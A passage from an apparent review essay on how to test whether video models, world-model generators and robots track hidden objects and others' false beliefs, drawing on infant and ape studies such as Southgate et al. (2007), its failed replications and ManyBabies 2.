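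It might also explain how ViT-H can score 84.2% on IntPhys, as measured by Xie and Alanwar, and still lose track of a ball within 0.27 seconds. On IntPhys the whole future is missing, so the predictor has no surroundings to copy from and has to use the past. The other two model sizes, which lost track of the ball even with sparse surroundings, scored only 61.4% and 54.2%, but three models are too few to establish the connection.

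### Higher benchmark scores without better tracking

The predictor can learn to keep track of hidden objects. Xie and Alanwar trained it for 3,000 more steps on drawn scenes in which a ball enters a box and the box later opens. Before this training, the reading for a ball in a moving box was 0.05 after half a second and fell to zero. Afterwards it was 1.00 for every delay up to 2.93 seconds, while the readings for a box that had never held a ball stayed at zero. ViT-H's accuracy on IntPhys rose from 84.2% to 93.3%.

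The model may have improved on IntPhys because it had learned to keep track of hidden objects. To test this, the researchers repeated the training with the same kind of scenes but never made the predictor fill in the inside of an opened box. They also tried scenes in which nothing moved, and scenes in which every object jumped to a random place in each frame.

| Extra training for ViT-H | Reading, ball in a closed box | Reading, moving ball after 1.07 s | IntPhys accuracy (%) |
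|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00–0.17 | 0.03 | 84.2 |
| Includes the inside of opened boxes | 1.00 | – | 93.3 |
| Same, without the inside of boxes | 0.00–0.30 | 0.88 | 94.3 |
| Nothing moves | 0.00–0.30 | 0.18 | 93.8 |
| Objects jump at random | 0.00–0.30 | 0.58 | 88.7 |

Training without boxes raised the score just as much, so learning about boxes was evidently not the cause. The score also does not reflect whether the model can follow a moving ball. The model trained on motionless scenes scored about five points higher than the one trained on jumping objects, but was much worse at keeping track of a moving ball. Even training on jumping objects raised the score by 4.5 points, probably because the model got used to drawn scenes.

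Training on real hands showed an even clearer separation between performance on the trained task and on IntPhys. The training aimed to make the model expect a coin in a hand that had closed over one, but not if someone had removed the coin first. In both training runs, the model was right on all the held-out clips from one collection, though there were only eight. Its IntPhys accuracy fell to 27.2% and 30.6% in the two runs, well below chance.

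The ranking of the models also depended on the rule for turning prediction errors into a score. Under another rule, training on moving scenes gave the highest score, 93.3%, while motionless and jumping scenes gave similar scores of 90.6% and 91.0%. This part of the study is less certain because Xie and Alanwar could not reproduce published scores with that rule. They got 70.0% for the released ViT-H, while others report 87 to 98% for V-JEPA models.

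The study has other limits. Its main results concern one model family and come from drawn scenes with one ball speed and one kind of background. The box training used the same drawing program as the test, so perfect readings were expected. With natural video as the background, the readings were between 0.85 and 0.97. The trained model may also have learned a rule that balls persist, without learning to check whether they do. Even when the end of a clip showed that the ball had gone, the model's readings for the earlier hidden period stayed between 0.65 and 1.00 for 1.6 seconds. Nobody has yet run this test on films of real objects going behind other objects, where the released models might do better.

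Even allowing for these limits, the benchmark is not a valid measure of tracking. Its scores rose without better tracking, and in the hand experiment they fell when tracking improved.

### Controls for a surprise test

In *An Account of Infants' Physical Reasoning*, Baillargeon, Li and colleagues (2009) draw the inference from longer looking on the condition that the experiment has appropriate controls. Tests of video models need such controls just as much. For the robot's cups, a tester could start with four clips modelled on the pupil study. In each clip, an opaque cup comes down over place A and later lifts.

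| Place A before the cup comes down | Place A after the cup lifts | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Possible |
| Ball | Empty | Impossible |
| Empty | Empty | Possible |
| Empty | Ball | Impossible |

The tester should compare clips with the same ending and measure surprise only in the frames after the cup lifts. If a ball is harder to predict than bare table, this will affect both clips equally.

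The clips that begin without a ball can also expose a fault in the measurement. When Xie and Alanwar tested VideoMAE, a model that reconstructs missing pixels, using a single-coloured ball, the readings indicated a ball in 73 to 100% of scenes in which it had never been visible. The fault disappeared when they used a chequered ball.

A further pair of clips should begin with the ball rolling off the table just as the cup comes down. Tests of Cosmos-Predict1-4B, an NVIDIA model that predicts video piece by piece, showed why this pair is needed. When the box moved, the model apparently registered a ball somewhere in the scene without connecting it to the box. It gave the ball's reappearance a higher likelihood when the ball had gone into the box than when the box had never held a ball, but no higher than when the ball had left the scene as the box closed. When the box stayed still, the model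 passed this stricter second comparison in 97% of scenes after about a second.

The possible and impossible videos must also contain the same amount of movement. On films of magic tricks, V-JEPA 2's prediction error rose and fell with the amount of movement, and did not rise specifically at the moments human viewers marked as surprising.

Two baselines make the scores easier to interpret. The tester should run an untrained copy of the network on the same clips, because they may contain clues unrelated to physics. On GRASP's videos about whether objects have support, untrained networks averaged 58%. The tester should also work out what a model would score by assuming the ball is still where it was last visible. That assumption is enough for the four clips above, so they test only whether the model remembers the ball. To test whether the model updates the ball's location, the tester has to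 swap two cups before lifting one.

The tester should choose the number of past frames and the scoring rule before seeing any results, and report scores under more than one rule.

### From surprise to action

Even with all these controls, surprise is a reaction to an outcome that has already appeared. A robot choosing between cups needs to estimate where the object is before it lifts one. An agent could have a large prediction error when a cup turns out to be empty and still not use its prediction to decide where to reach.

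Dunn and Bremner cite experiments in which eight-month-old infants looked longer when an object hidden in one of two places was taken out of the other. Yet nine-month-olds often search the wrong place themselves in the A-not-B task, so whatever makes infants look longer does not reliably guide where they search.

The question is wider for V-JEPA, because the model predicts only as an observer and cannot take actions into account. A related model, V-JEPA 2-AC, does predict the results of actions, and robots can use it to plan. Xie and Alanwar did not test it, so their results do not show where a robot using it would look for a hidden ball. They did find that V-JEPA's encoder registered the contents of a closed box but its predictor lost them, which shows that one part of a system can contain information that another part barely uses. The section "Reading beliefs from inside the network" discusses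 this problem.

An agent can score poorly on a surprise test and still act successfully. A robot might write down the ball's position and reach for the right cup, even if its video predictor fails on every pair of possible and impossible videos.

After showing the clips, the tester should stage the same hiding events in front of the same robot and let it search for the ball. Suppose its measured surprise is higher for the impossible clips, and it reliably picks the right cup when the cups are transparent, but it picks at random when they are opaque. Then some part of the system encodes an expectation about the ball that does not control the arm.

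## Tests that hide a generated scene and then show it again

A surprise test shows a model a finished video and measures the model's reaction to the ending. If the model generates video, a tester can have it generate the ending instead.

Robots can practise inside scenes made by video generators, or use them to preview the results of their actions. Suppose a robot turns on a stove under a pan, turns away and then looks back. In a real kitchen, the pan is now hot. If a generated pan stops heating whenever it is out of view, the robot may learn that it is safe to leave a pan heating unattended. Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, point out that as generated worlds get larger, a smaller fraction of each is in view at any moment, so more events must take place out of view.

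### Looking away and back

*Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026) introduced WRBench, a benchmark that tests whether generated events continue while the camera points elsewhere. In one test, the model receives a picture of a bedroom with a cat on the floor, a prompt describing the cat jumping onto the bed, and a request to turn the camera away and back. When the camera returns, the cat should be on the bed.

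The benchmark has 25 groups of scenes, each with four kinds of event. The target may move, change in place (as when someone folds a blanket), do both or do neither. The camera stays still, turns left to right or turns right to left. Lu and colleagues scored 9,600 videos from 23 models.

If the cat is still on the floor at the end, the event may have stopped while it was out of view, or the camera may never have turned. The evaluation therefore asks these questions in order:

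1. Did the camera turn as requested?
2. Did the picture stay intact, without cuts or collapsing objects?
3. While the target was in view, were its position and state right?
4. Did the target leave the view and return in a form clear enough to judge?
5. If so, were its position and state right when it returned?

For the last question, a model that can watch video acts as the judge and answers yes-or-no questions about the returned target. The score for each question is the probability the judge gives to "yes" if "yes" would mean that the ending is right, or one minus that probability if "yes" would mean that it is wrong. The final score is the average over all the questions, so 0.66 does not mean that 66% of the endings were right. A judge that could not tell right endings from wrong ones and gave every answer a probability of one half would produce a score of 0.5.

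### Which videos count

Only 2,073 of the 9,600 videos, or 22%, counted towards the final score. Lu and colleagues excluded the rest because a video in which a cat never leaves the picture can't test how a model handles hidden events. Without this rule, a model could score well by not turning the camera. *MemoBench* (2026), a similar benchmark, found that models without camera controls got inflated consistency scores by generating nearly motionless video.

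The share of usable videos depends heavily on what a model receives besides the first picture and the prompt.

| Model | Extra input | Usable returns | State score in view | State score on return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen3C | Stored 3D record of the scene | 73.0% | 0.558 | 0.640 |
| InSpatio World 14B | Source video | 62.3% | 0.668 | 0.664 |
| HyDRA | Source video | 33.2% | 0.500 | 0.445 |
| Wan-Fun 2.1, 14B | Camera path | 18.2% | 0.530 | 0.621 |
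| Wan-Fun 2.1, 1.3B | Camera path | 13.8% | 0.513 | 0.657 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | None | 6.3% | 0.759 | 0.642 |
| WanX2.1 I2V Turbo | None | 1.0% | 0.651 | 0.777 |

WanX2.1 has the highest state score on return of the 23 models, but that score is based on only three videos. The two state scores in each row can't be compared directly, because the first covers all of a model's videos and the second covers only those with a usable return.

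The selection can make models look better than they are. If the cat has vanished when the camera comes back, the generator has clearly failed at object permanence, but the video doesn't count towards the final score because it has no returned target to judge. The selection can also work against a model. Ma and colleagues found that when camera-controlled models do keep an event going, they tend to ignore the instruction to turn the camera. Those videos don't count either, although they wouldn't show that the model can continue an event out of view.

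Scene layout also matters. Right-to-left camera turns produced a usable return about 40% of the time, compared with 13% for left-to-right turns, partly because some targets start where a left-to-right turn never takes them out of view. All 91 usable returns from the larger Wan-Fun model came from right-to-left turns.

A tester should report separately how many videos failed because the camera did not turn, the target stayed in view, or the target never came back. The tester should also compare two models on the scenes that both brought back into view.

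### Does the event stop when the camera turns away?

Lu and colleagues conclude that when a target comes back into view, current models typically show it as it was when it left, instead of continuing the event. In one clip, someone knocks over a cup while the camera is turned away, and the cup is upright when the camera returns.

The average scores are weaker evidence for this than the clips. A model that froze everything out of view should do best when the event changes nothing. Yet the average state score on return was 0.618 for events with neither kind of change and 0.668 for events in which the target only moved. Some of the shortfall must have another cause, such as objects that come back deformed or low-confidence answers from the judge.

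Unlike WRBench, STEVO-Bench, a benchmark by Ma and colleagues, compares the same kinds of process in full view and out of view. Its 225 tasks include pouring water and letting the air out of a mattress. It hides the process by blocking the camera, turning off the lights or turning the camera away. In videos generated by Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro, the process advanced 84.6% of the time when it stayed in view and 17.4% of the time when the view was interrupted. These models could evidently generate the processes, so the main difficulty was continuing them out of view.

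Models in WRBench have the most trouble with changes that happen in place. Adding an in-place change to an event lowered the state score on return by 0.068 on average, while adding a movement raised it by 0.038. Gen3C, which redraws the scene from a stored 3D record, scored 0.711 when the target moved and 0.559 when it changed in place. A record of where surfaces were does not include later changes. Ma and colleagues saw the same weakness in VMem, a model with a memory for past views, which reproduced the first frame accurately but did not advance the event.

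Larger models have not solved the problem. In the Wan-Fun 2.1 family, the state score on return was 0.66 for the model with 1.3 billion parameters and 0.62 for the one with 14 billion. But the larger model had 91 usable videos and the smaller one 69. The larger model could have matched the smaller one's average on 69 videos and still scored 0.62 overall by averaging 0.51 on the other 22. So the result is good evidence that size alone did not help, but not that size did harm. The 23 models tested don't include Wan 3.0 Prime or MiniMax H3, two newer generators that did well in a test described below.

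### How far to trust the judge

To check the automatic scores, Lu and colleagues collected 2,547 human verdicts, each comparing two videos on one aspect. For the target's state on return, they could compare these verdicts with the automatic score on 136 pairs. People preferred the video with the worse automatic score in only eight of those pairs. For the target's position on return, this happened in one pair.

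This supports using the score to rank videos, but it is weaker evidence that the score can show whether a given ending is right. If the cat is on the floor in both videos of a pair, people and the judge can agree on which is better even though both videos are wrong. *World Observer* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2026) shows two cases in which a judge of this type accepted incorrect motion. In the first, the judge answered that an object's motion was consistent before, during and after its absence, although the object had stopped. In the second, it accepted a car that came back on a path that didn't fit its earlier motion. Two cases cannot show how common these errors are, but in the first, the judge missed the kind of failure that a look-away test should detect.

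Choi and colleagues instead estimate each object's position in three dimensions just before it leaves the view and just after it returns. They compare this displacement, d, with the displacement in the real or simulated reference video, r:

motion score = max(0, d · r ÷ max(|d|, |r|)²)

The dot product d · r is positive when the two displacements point in broadly the same direction. An object that should have moved two metres but moved only one metre in the right direction gets 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. An object that froze or moved the wrong way gets 0. The score makes freezing easy to detect, but it cannot show whether someone folded a blanket.

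### Training a generator on hidden objects

Two projects from autumn 2026 try to fix the problem. One, *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, uses more training. The team wrote 150 programs that produce animated scenes, 90 about hidden objects and 60 about solid ones. Each program made 10,000 clips with varied colours, lighting and other details. PWM-WROP, a model with 16 billion parameters, learned to continue each clip from its midpoint, so it had to generate the moment when a screen moved aside or a box opened.

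Twenty people then compared continuations from 14 models without knowing which model had made them. PWM-WROP came third overall and first among the four models that continue a clip from its last frames. It led the next of these four by about 220 Elo points, so raters would be expected to prefer its video nearly four times in five. Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3 tied for first, but they generate the whole event instead of continuing the clip.

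One test resembles the robot's cup task. Three cups sit on a turntable with a ball under the front one, and the turntable makes half a turn. In the example shown, PWM-WROP's video has the cup that moved to the back being lifted to reveal the ball. In the video from Seedance 2.5, another video generator, the cup now at the front is lifted and the ball appears there.

The ranking does not show how much the training helped, because the 14 models do not include the version of PWM-WROP from before the training. The ranking also reflects realism and agreement with the prompt, which raters judged together with object permanence. PWM-WROP ranked first on tasks where a moving screen hid still objects, third on tasks where objects passed behind something or were inside a container, and eighth on collisions. These rankings rest on few comparisons, but they suggest that the training helped more with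 hidden objects than with physics in general.

The study also does not show that the gain carries over to new kinds of hiding. The exam has two new clips from each of the 150 programs that made the training data, so the trained model had already seen every kind of hiding in it. It uses screens, tunnels and containers, but does not turn the camera away as WRBench does. The researchers could test transfer by leaving all the container tasks out of training, then comparing the trained and untrained models on those tasks in the exam.

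### Adding a second view

Choi and colleagues change the generator so that it covers more of the scene than the agent sees. Their model, World Observer, generates two videos at once, the agent's ordinary view and a low-resolution panorama that covers every direction. When a pedestrian walks out of the agent's view, the panorama still shows them, and the model uses it to draw their return.

On synthetic street scenes, the average motion score was 0.387 without the panorama video and 0.531 with it. But this score again covers only objects that left and came back, and that share fell from 67.4% to 58.0% when the model generated the panorama. Counting the missing objects as zero gives roughly 0.26 without the panorama and 0.31 with it, which is still a gain but a smaller one.

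A version with two panoramas from different places brought back 72.2% of objects and had a motion score of 0.528, which gives about 0.38 by the same calculation. This version had also trained longer on synthetic scenes, so the second panorama may not explain all of the improvement.

The test clips were new, but they came from the same sources as the training clips and used the same back-and-forth camera movement. Choi and colleagues show examples in which a second panorama keeps track of objects behind an obstacle, but they give no separate scores for new kinds of hiding. The model also needs a panorama of the scene to start from, and the prompt describes what happens out of view, so the model has to simulate a described event, which is easier than working out what probably happened.

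### From the generator to the agent

A generator that shows the cat on the bed when the camera returns has produced the right ending, but it may not have kept track of the cat while it was out of view. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) distinguishes the world, a video of it and the state that a model represents, and notes that a video model may construct this state from a whole sequence instead of updating it as events unfold. The bed is also in the prompt, so the model could draw the cat there when the camera returns without having represented the jump. Similarly, in the surprise tests, Xie and Alanwar found that V-JEPA 2 could do well on a benchmark and still lose track of a moving ball.

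Practising inside a generator that tracks everything would not give a robot the same ability. The generator replaces only the room, so the robot still needs its own memory. A robot whose input no longer includes the moment when the object was hidden would fail the cups task in a perfect simulation for the same reason it fails in a real room.

A generator that freezes hidden events can also cause an error in the belief update's T, the probabilities of how the world changes. If the cups never change places during a blackout, the robot learns that the probability of an unseen swap is zero. It could then remember perfectly that the ball went under A and still be too sure that the ball is there.

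If the robot plans with the generator, the generator's mistakes can directly affect its choices, unless the robot keeps the hidden state somewhere else. In *Programmable World Model*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) do this for games by having an ordinary program store and update every character, including those off screen, while the video model only draws the result. On their own benchmark of combat scenes, the videos showed the right number of living characters 94% of the time and the right state 98%. A robot planning with such a system could act correctly on hidden facts that its video model had never tracked.

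Planning also requires the probability of each outcome, and one video shows only one outcome. In the example of the robot's cups, a good generator should show the ball at B in about 30 of 100 videos that start from the same scene and include a blackout. WRBench cannot test whether a generator shows each outcome at the right rate, because each of its events has only one correct ending.

None of these projects trained a robot in the generated scenes and then tested what it had learned. A tester could train two copies of the same robot model, one in a generator that freezes hidden events and one in a generator that continues them, and then test both on the real cups with a swap during the blackout. If only the second copy accounts for the swap, the difference came from the generator. If both go back to A, the tester should check the robot's memory before attributing the failure to either generator.

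## False-belief tests without words

In each test so far, the hidden fact has been about an object. A robot that shares a room with people may also have to predict what someone will do when that person missed something the robot saw, as in the visitor trials of the cups specification. Psychologists first tested this ability in children by telling them a story and asking a question. Infants and apes can't take such a test, and neither can a robot control model that outputs only movements, so people who evaluate robots have most to learn from the wordless versions.

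### Maxi's chocolate

Wimmer and Perner (1983), in *Beliefs about beliefs*, told stories to children aged three to nine. In the best known, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in one cupboard and goes out to play. His mother moves it to another cupboard while he is away, and the child hearing the story has to point to where Maxi will look when he comes back. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both of the stories they heard, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds.

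A right answer may not show that the child understands Maxi's belief. Medical Xpress (2021) describes a version with three boxes. Maxi leaves his chocolate in the blue box, his mother moves it to the green one, and the red one stays empty. Asked where Maxi will look, four- and five-year-olds chose the blue box half the time and the red box half the time. They apparently understood that Maxi didn't know where the chocolate was, and concluded that he would go to a wrong box. With only two boxes, a child who reasons this way always answers correctly. A test therefore needs at least three hiding places, or some other way to tell whether the child attributes a false belief to Maxi or only ignorance.

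### Surprise at where somebody reaches

Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, measured how long infants looked instead of asking them a question. The university's announcement, *Psychological reasoning begins earlier than had been thought, study shows* (2005), describes 56 infants, each on a parent's lap, facing an actor across a table that held a toy slice of watermelon and two boxes. The actor hid the toy in the green box. She then saw some of its later movements and missed others, which left her with a true or false belief that it was in either the green box or the yellow one. Finally, she reached into one of the boxes. Seven infants saw each of the eight combinations of belief and reach.

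The infants looked longer when the actor reached into a box where she had no reason to expect the toy. HealthDay's *Infants Are Able to 'Read' the Mind* gives the example of an actor who knew the toy was in the green box but reached into the yellow one. When the actor had a false belief about where the toy was, infants looked longer if she reached into the box that actually held it.

Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007), in *Action Anticipation through Attribution of False Belief By Two-Year-Olds*, pointed out that this does not show which box the infants expected her to choose. The infants may have thought only that she didn't know where the toy was and, like the children with three boxes, expected an ignorant person to choose wrongly. They would then look longer when she chose correctly, without attributing any particular belief to her.

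### Looking ahead of an action

Southgate and colleagues instead measured where children looked before the actor moved. On a screen, a woman sits behind a panel with two windows, and a closed box sits in front of each window. A puppet bear hides a ball in one of the boxes, the windows light up, a chime sounds, and 1.75 seconds later the woman reaches through the window above the ball. From two practice trials, the child learns that the light and the chime come before a reach.

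In the test, a telephone rings behind the woman and she turns around. While her back is turned, the bear takes the ball away, leaving both boxes empty, so the child has no object to stare at. A child who only expects an ignorant person to make a mistake also has no reason to prefer one window, because the woman will be wrong at either.

In one version, the woman sees the ball go into the left box and then the right one before the telephone rings, so she should search on the right. The bear returns to close the left lid just before the ringing starts, which draws her attention back to the left. In the other version, she sees the ball go only into the left box. While she is turned away, the bear moves it to the right box and then removes it, so she should search on the left. Most of the simpler rules a child could use to decide where to look fail in one version or the other.

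| What the child goes by | Look when the woman should search right | Look when the woman should search left |
|---|---|---|
| The ball's first place | Left | Left |
| The ball's last place | Right | Right |
| The last place the woman paid attention to | Left | Left |
| The last place where the woman saw the ball | Right | Left |
| Where the woman believes the ball is | Right | Left |

Southgate and colleagues tested 36 two-year-olds and analysed 20 of them. Most of the others had not looked at the correct window in the second practice trial. Seventeen of the 20 looked first at the window that matched the woman's false belief (nine of ten in one version and eight of ten in the other). They also spent nearly twice as long looking at it as at the other window (956 milliseconds against 496).

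The last two rows of the table are identical, and Southgate and colleagues conceded that a child could have succeeded by expecting people to look for things where they last saw them. Before that problem became urgent, other laboratories had trouble replicating the result.

### The failed replications

Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 two-year-olds, half in Copenhagen and half in Budapest. The team included two of the original researchers. They used the original films, but replaced the telephone with a bell because infants in 2019 might not recognise a telephone's ring.

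After exclusions for reasons such as inattention and technical errors, 90 children remained. In the second practice trial, where the woman knew where the ball was, 49 of them looked first to the correct side. Of those 49, 22 looked to the correct side in the false-belief test. Both results are consistent with guessing.

The original practice trial was hardly more convincing. In that trial, 20 of 31 children looked at the correct window, and if all of them had been guessing, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time. Kampis and colleagues suggest that the trial may have selected children who happened to look the right way, rather than children who predicted what the woman would do.

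Attempts with adults have also had mixed results. Kulke, Wübker and Rakoczy (2019), in *Is implicit Theory of Mind real but hard to detect?*, made new films in which the actress wants chocolate instead of a ball. They tested 217 adults and could use the data from 125. They excluded 58 for not looking longer at the correct window in the last practice trial. In both false-belief versions described above, the adults' first looks were at chance. The adults did look longer at the correct window when it was also above the chocolate's last location, but they had no clear preference when the chocolate had last been under the other window.

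An added control makes the result harder to interpret. The actress in this control watched someone take the chocolate away, so she had no reason to reach into either box. If the adults had simply been looking at where the chocolate had last been, their preference for that place should have been just as strong here. It was weaker and no longer significant, and neither explanation fits all the looking times.

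A replication database, FORRT's *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year*, lists three failed attempts to repeat the 2007 study. However, *Evidence of spontaneous mentalizing in children* (2025) found that neurotypical children looked ahead to the correct place above chance when the agent's belief was false, but not reliably when it was true. The researchers had expected them to succeed at both, and went on to analyse only the false-belief trials. It is odd for children to succeed only when the agent is wrong if they are tracking what the agent knows.

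### A bear, a mouse and 1,224 participants

ManyBabies 2, a collaboration that included researchers from both the original studies and the failed replications, began with something simpler than false belief. It tested whether toddlers and adults look ahead differently depending on whether an agent knows where something is. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025), a doctoral thesis by one of the team, contains the full manuscript.

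The films show a bear chasing a mouse. The mouse runs into a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, comes out at one of its two exits and hides in a box there. The bear follows. While the bear is inside the tunnel, the eye tracker records which exit the viewer watches. After four practice trials, the mouse changes boxes. In the knowledge condition, the bear watches the mouse move to its final box. In the ignorance condition, the bear stands outside with its back turned the whole time the mouse is hiding.

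The team analysed data from 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. The figures below are estimates from its statistical models, given as percentages of the time viewers spent looking at the two exits.

| Time spent looking at the exit near the mouse | Last practice trial | Bear knows | Bear does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 76% | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 62% | 56% | 66% |

The adults behaved as the team had predicted. The toddlers looked at the mouse's exit in both conditions, but more when the bear did not know where the mouse was. Their looking times favored a difference between the conditions over no difference by about 21 to 1, though their first looks gave only weak evidence of one. Neither age nor how well a toddler had anticipated in the practice trials made a clear difference.

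The team offers several explanations for the toddlers' results. Toddlers may have been losing interest in the knowledge trial, since they had already seen the bear watch the mouse hide four times. They may have been too busy following the mouse to notice what the bear saw. While the mouse changed boxes, toddlers looked back and forth between the two animals about 1.3 times on average, compared with about 2.5 times for adults. Or toddlers may have understood that the bear was lost and expected the mouse to give it a signal, which would make the mouse's exit the interesting one. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

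When the bear had not seen the mouse enter either box, the adults looked more at the wrong exit. Even adults, then, seem to expect an ignorant agent to go to the wrong place. If a test offers only two places and leaves the object in one of them, a look at the empty one does not show that the viewer has attributed a false belief.

### A missing ability or an insensitive measure

The failed replications do not show that two-year-olds lack a concept of false belief. In the study by Kampis and colleagues, half the children failed to look ahead even when the woman knew where the ball was. Because the test used looking ahead to measure the children's predictions, the false-belief trials could not show what the children understood. Kampis and colleagues therefore call their results uninterpretable as evidence about the ability itself, while insisting that nobody should go on citing the 2007 study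 as evidence for it.

A measure can also fail to detect an ability in people who plainly have it. Kampis and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and Leslie in which the object stayed in the scene but in a place the agent didn't know about. If asked, any adult could have said where the agent would mistakenly search, but the adults tested did not look there in advance, so their gaze evidently did not reflect their predictions.

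The ManyBabies 2 result is harder to dismiss, because the toddlers did look ahead in the practice trials and the same films worked with adults. But it is not straightforward evidence that toddlers lack the ability either. They looked at the mouse's exit by different amounts in the two conditions, so something that differed between the conditions affected them. We can't tell from the study whether it was the bear's ignorance or the different course of events, and testing more toddlers with the same films would not settle which it was. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, draw a similar lesson from ten years of such projects, in which larger samples often made measurement problems more obvious without solving them.

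For a robot, the equivalent of the practice trial is a scene in which the visitor sees everything. If the robot can't predict the visitor's choice there, its failures with a mistaken visitor don't show whether it can attribute beliefs. A tester can run the same frozen model hundreds of times and doesn't need to discard more than half of the subjects, as Kampis and colleagues had to.

### The behaviour-rule problem

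Suppose the measure works and the robot predicts that a mistaken visitor will go to the wrong cup. It may still not have attributed a belief. A behaviour rule is a learned link from what others visibly do to what they do next, with no belief attributed. The psychologists Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued in 2003 that experiments with chimpanzees could not distinguish such rules from an understanding of minds. Their argument can be set out as follows:

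1. Nobody can see a belief. Anyone who attributes one has to infer it from something visible, such as whether the visitor was facing the table when the ball moved.
2. To predict what the visitor will do, one then needs a link from beliefs to actions, for example that people search where they think a thing is.
3. Together, these steps lead from a visible situation to an action.
4. A system could learn the same connection directly, for example that people search in the place they were facing when the object was last there.
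5. If the test uses a situation that such a rule covers, a system with the rule and a system that attributes beliefs will make the same prediction.

So passing the test is not evidence for one system over the other. More trials of the same kind do not help distinguish them, nor does a condition in which the visitor stays and watches, because the rule also works in that condition.

The fourth step is the most open to challenge. Southgate and colleagues reply that it would take very many separate rules to account for everything two-year-olds do with other people, from lying to pointing out toys that a parent hasn't seen. That reply is reasonable for a child, who has had only two years to learn, but much less convincing for a robot control model trained on a lot of video of people looking for things. Such a model has had ample opportunity to learn rules about where people search, and the tester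 usually can't check what the videos contained.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes raised a different objection. She proposed that infants and apes may pass these tests without even using a rule about people, through general effects of attention and memory that she called submentalising. In the films of Southgate and colleagues, the ringing telephone might distract the child, who then remembers little of what follows. When the windows light up, the child would look at the last place where they clearly remember the ball, which is where it was when the telephone rang. This gives the right answer in both versions of the test without the child thinking about the woman. Partly for this reason, Kulke and colleagues had the actress in their films answer the telephone so that it stopped ringing.

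### Great apes and a man with a stick

Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, adapted Southgate and colleagues' two versions to test chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. They made the story more exciting, in case apes had failed earlier tests out of boredom. In one film, an actor in an ape costume attacks a man and hides in one of two haystacks. The man leaves through a door to fetch a stick. The costumed actor switches haystacks before the man leaves in one version and after he leaves in the other. In both versions, the actor then runs away while the man is gone, and the man comes back and approaches with his stick. In a second experiment, the costumed actor steals a stone and hides it in one of two boxes, and the man comes back to search for it.

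Thirty apes looked at one of the haystacks as the man approached, and 20 of them looked first at the one where he should have thought his attacker was. If apes looked at random, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one experiment in ten. In the experiment with the boxes, 17 of 22 apes looked first at the correct one, and random looking would produce a split at least that uneven in only about one experiment in 60. The evidence therefore comes mainly from the experiment with the boxes.

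Heyes responded in *Apes submentalise* (2017) that the apes might have been reacting to low-level features of the films, and suggested showing them the same movements without any people. Krupenye and colleagues did this in *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis* (2017), replacing the actors with inanimate shapes. The apes still watched the important events, but they looked in anticipation much less often and showed no significant preference for the correct place.

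This makes submentalising less likely, because the distracting departures and returns were still in the film. But the control is weaker than it seems, because apes may not expect a moving shape to go anywhere in particular, and then the eye tracker would have no prediction to record. We can learn little from where subjects look if they rarely look at either place in time, as with the two-year-olds who did not look ahead in the practice trial. The control also doesn't address the behaviour-rule problem, because a rule about how people search would not apply to shapes.

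### The goggles test

To rule out the explanation that the subject is following a behaviour rule, an experimenter has to change what the other agent can see without changing anything the subject can observe about that agent. Heyes proposed a way to do this in 1998, and Povinelli and Vonk later recommended a version of it. The subject tries on two pairs of goggles of different colours and finds that it can see through one pair but not the other. It then meets somebody wearing one of the pairs. The subject has never seen how people behave in these goggles, so it can't have learned a rule about that, but it can use its own experience to work out whether the wearer can see.

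In 2011, Senju and colleagues gave 18-month-old infants experience with blindfolds. One group wore a blindfold they could see through, and the other wore an opaque one. Later, only the infants who had worn the opaque blindfold looked to where a blindfolded actress should have falsely believed a toy was. The study built on films and a measure whose results later failed to replicate, so it needs its own replication before it can count as strong evidence.

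In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) let each ape get to know one of two barriers that looked alike from a distance. One was opaque, but an animal close up could see through the other. The apes then watched a film in which a man hid behind such a barrier while a costumed actor moved an object. Only the apes with experience of the opaque barrier looked ahead to the object's old place when the man came out to get it. All the apes saw the same film, so a rule based only on what was visible in it would have made both groups look at the same place.

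This is the strongest evidence so far that any nonhuman animal anticipates actions based on false beliefs, but critics can still dispute it. They can say the apes learned that the barrier blocks the line between an eye and an object, then applied a familiar rule that individuals search where they last had a clear line to the thing they want. On this account, the apes worked out what the man could see but had no concept of what he believed. This rule is much more abstract than the ones Povinelli and Vonk had in mind, because it depends on a fact that the ape could learn only from its own experience of looking through the barrier. Whether such a rule is an alternative to attributing a mental state or a simple form of it is partly a matter of definition.

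A critic can also question the measure, since anticipatory looking has been unreliable in humans. The ape studies are also smaller than the largest human studies. Kampis and colleagues rightly say that their failure with two-year-olds does not cancel positive results in other species, but it makes an independent replication with apes more valuable. An ape also risks nothing by glancing at a place, and none of these studies shows that it would use its prediction to get something it wants. Psychologists have therefore also studied competition over food and the hiding of food from rivals (see "What the results mean for deception and oversight").

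### Machine versions that score surprise

Two benchmarks from 2021 apply the surprise method to models that watch other agents act. In the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, by Gandhi, Stojnić and colleagues, simple shapes move around a small grid seen from above. A model first watches eight short episodes. In one task, these show a shape that always goes to the same one of two objects. The objects then trade places, and the shape goes either to the same object in its new position or to the other object in the familiar position. The model is right if its prediction error is higher when the shape changes its goal. Other tasks test whether the model predicts that agents will take efficient routes and whether it keeps one agent's preferences separate from another's.

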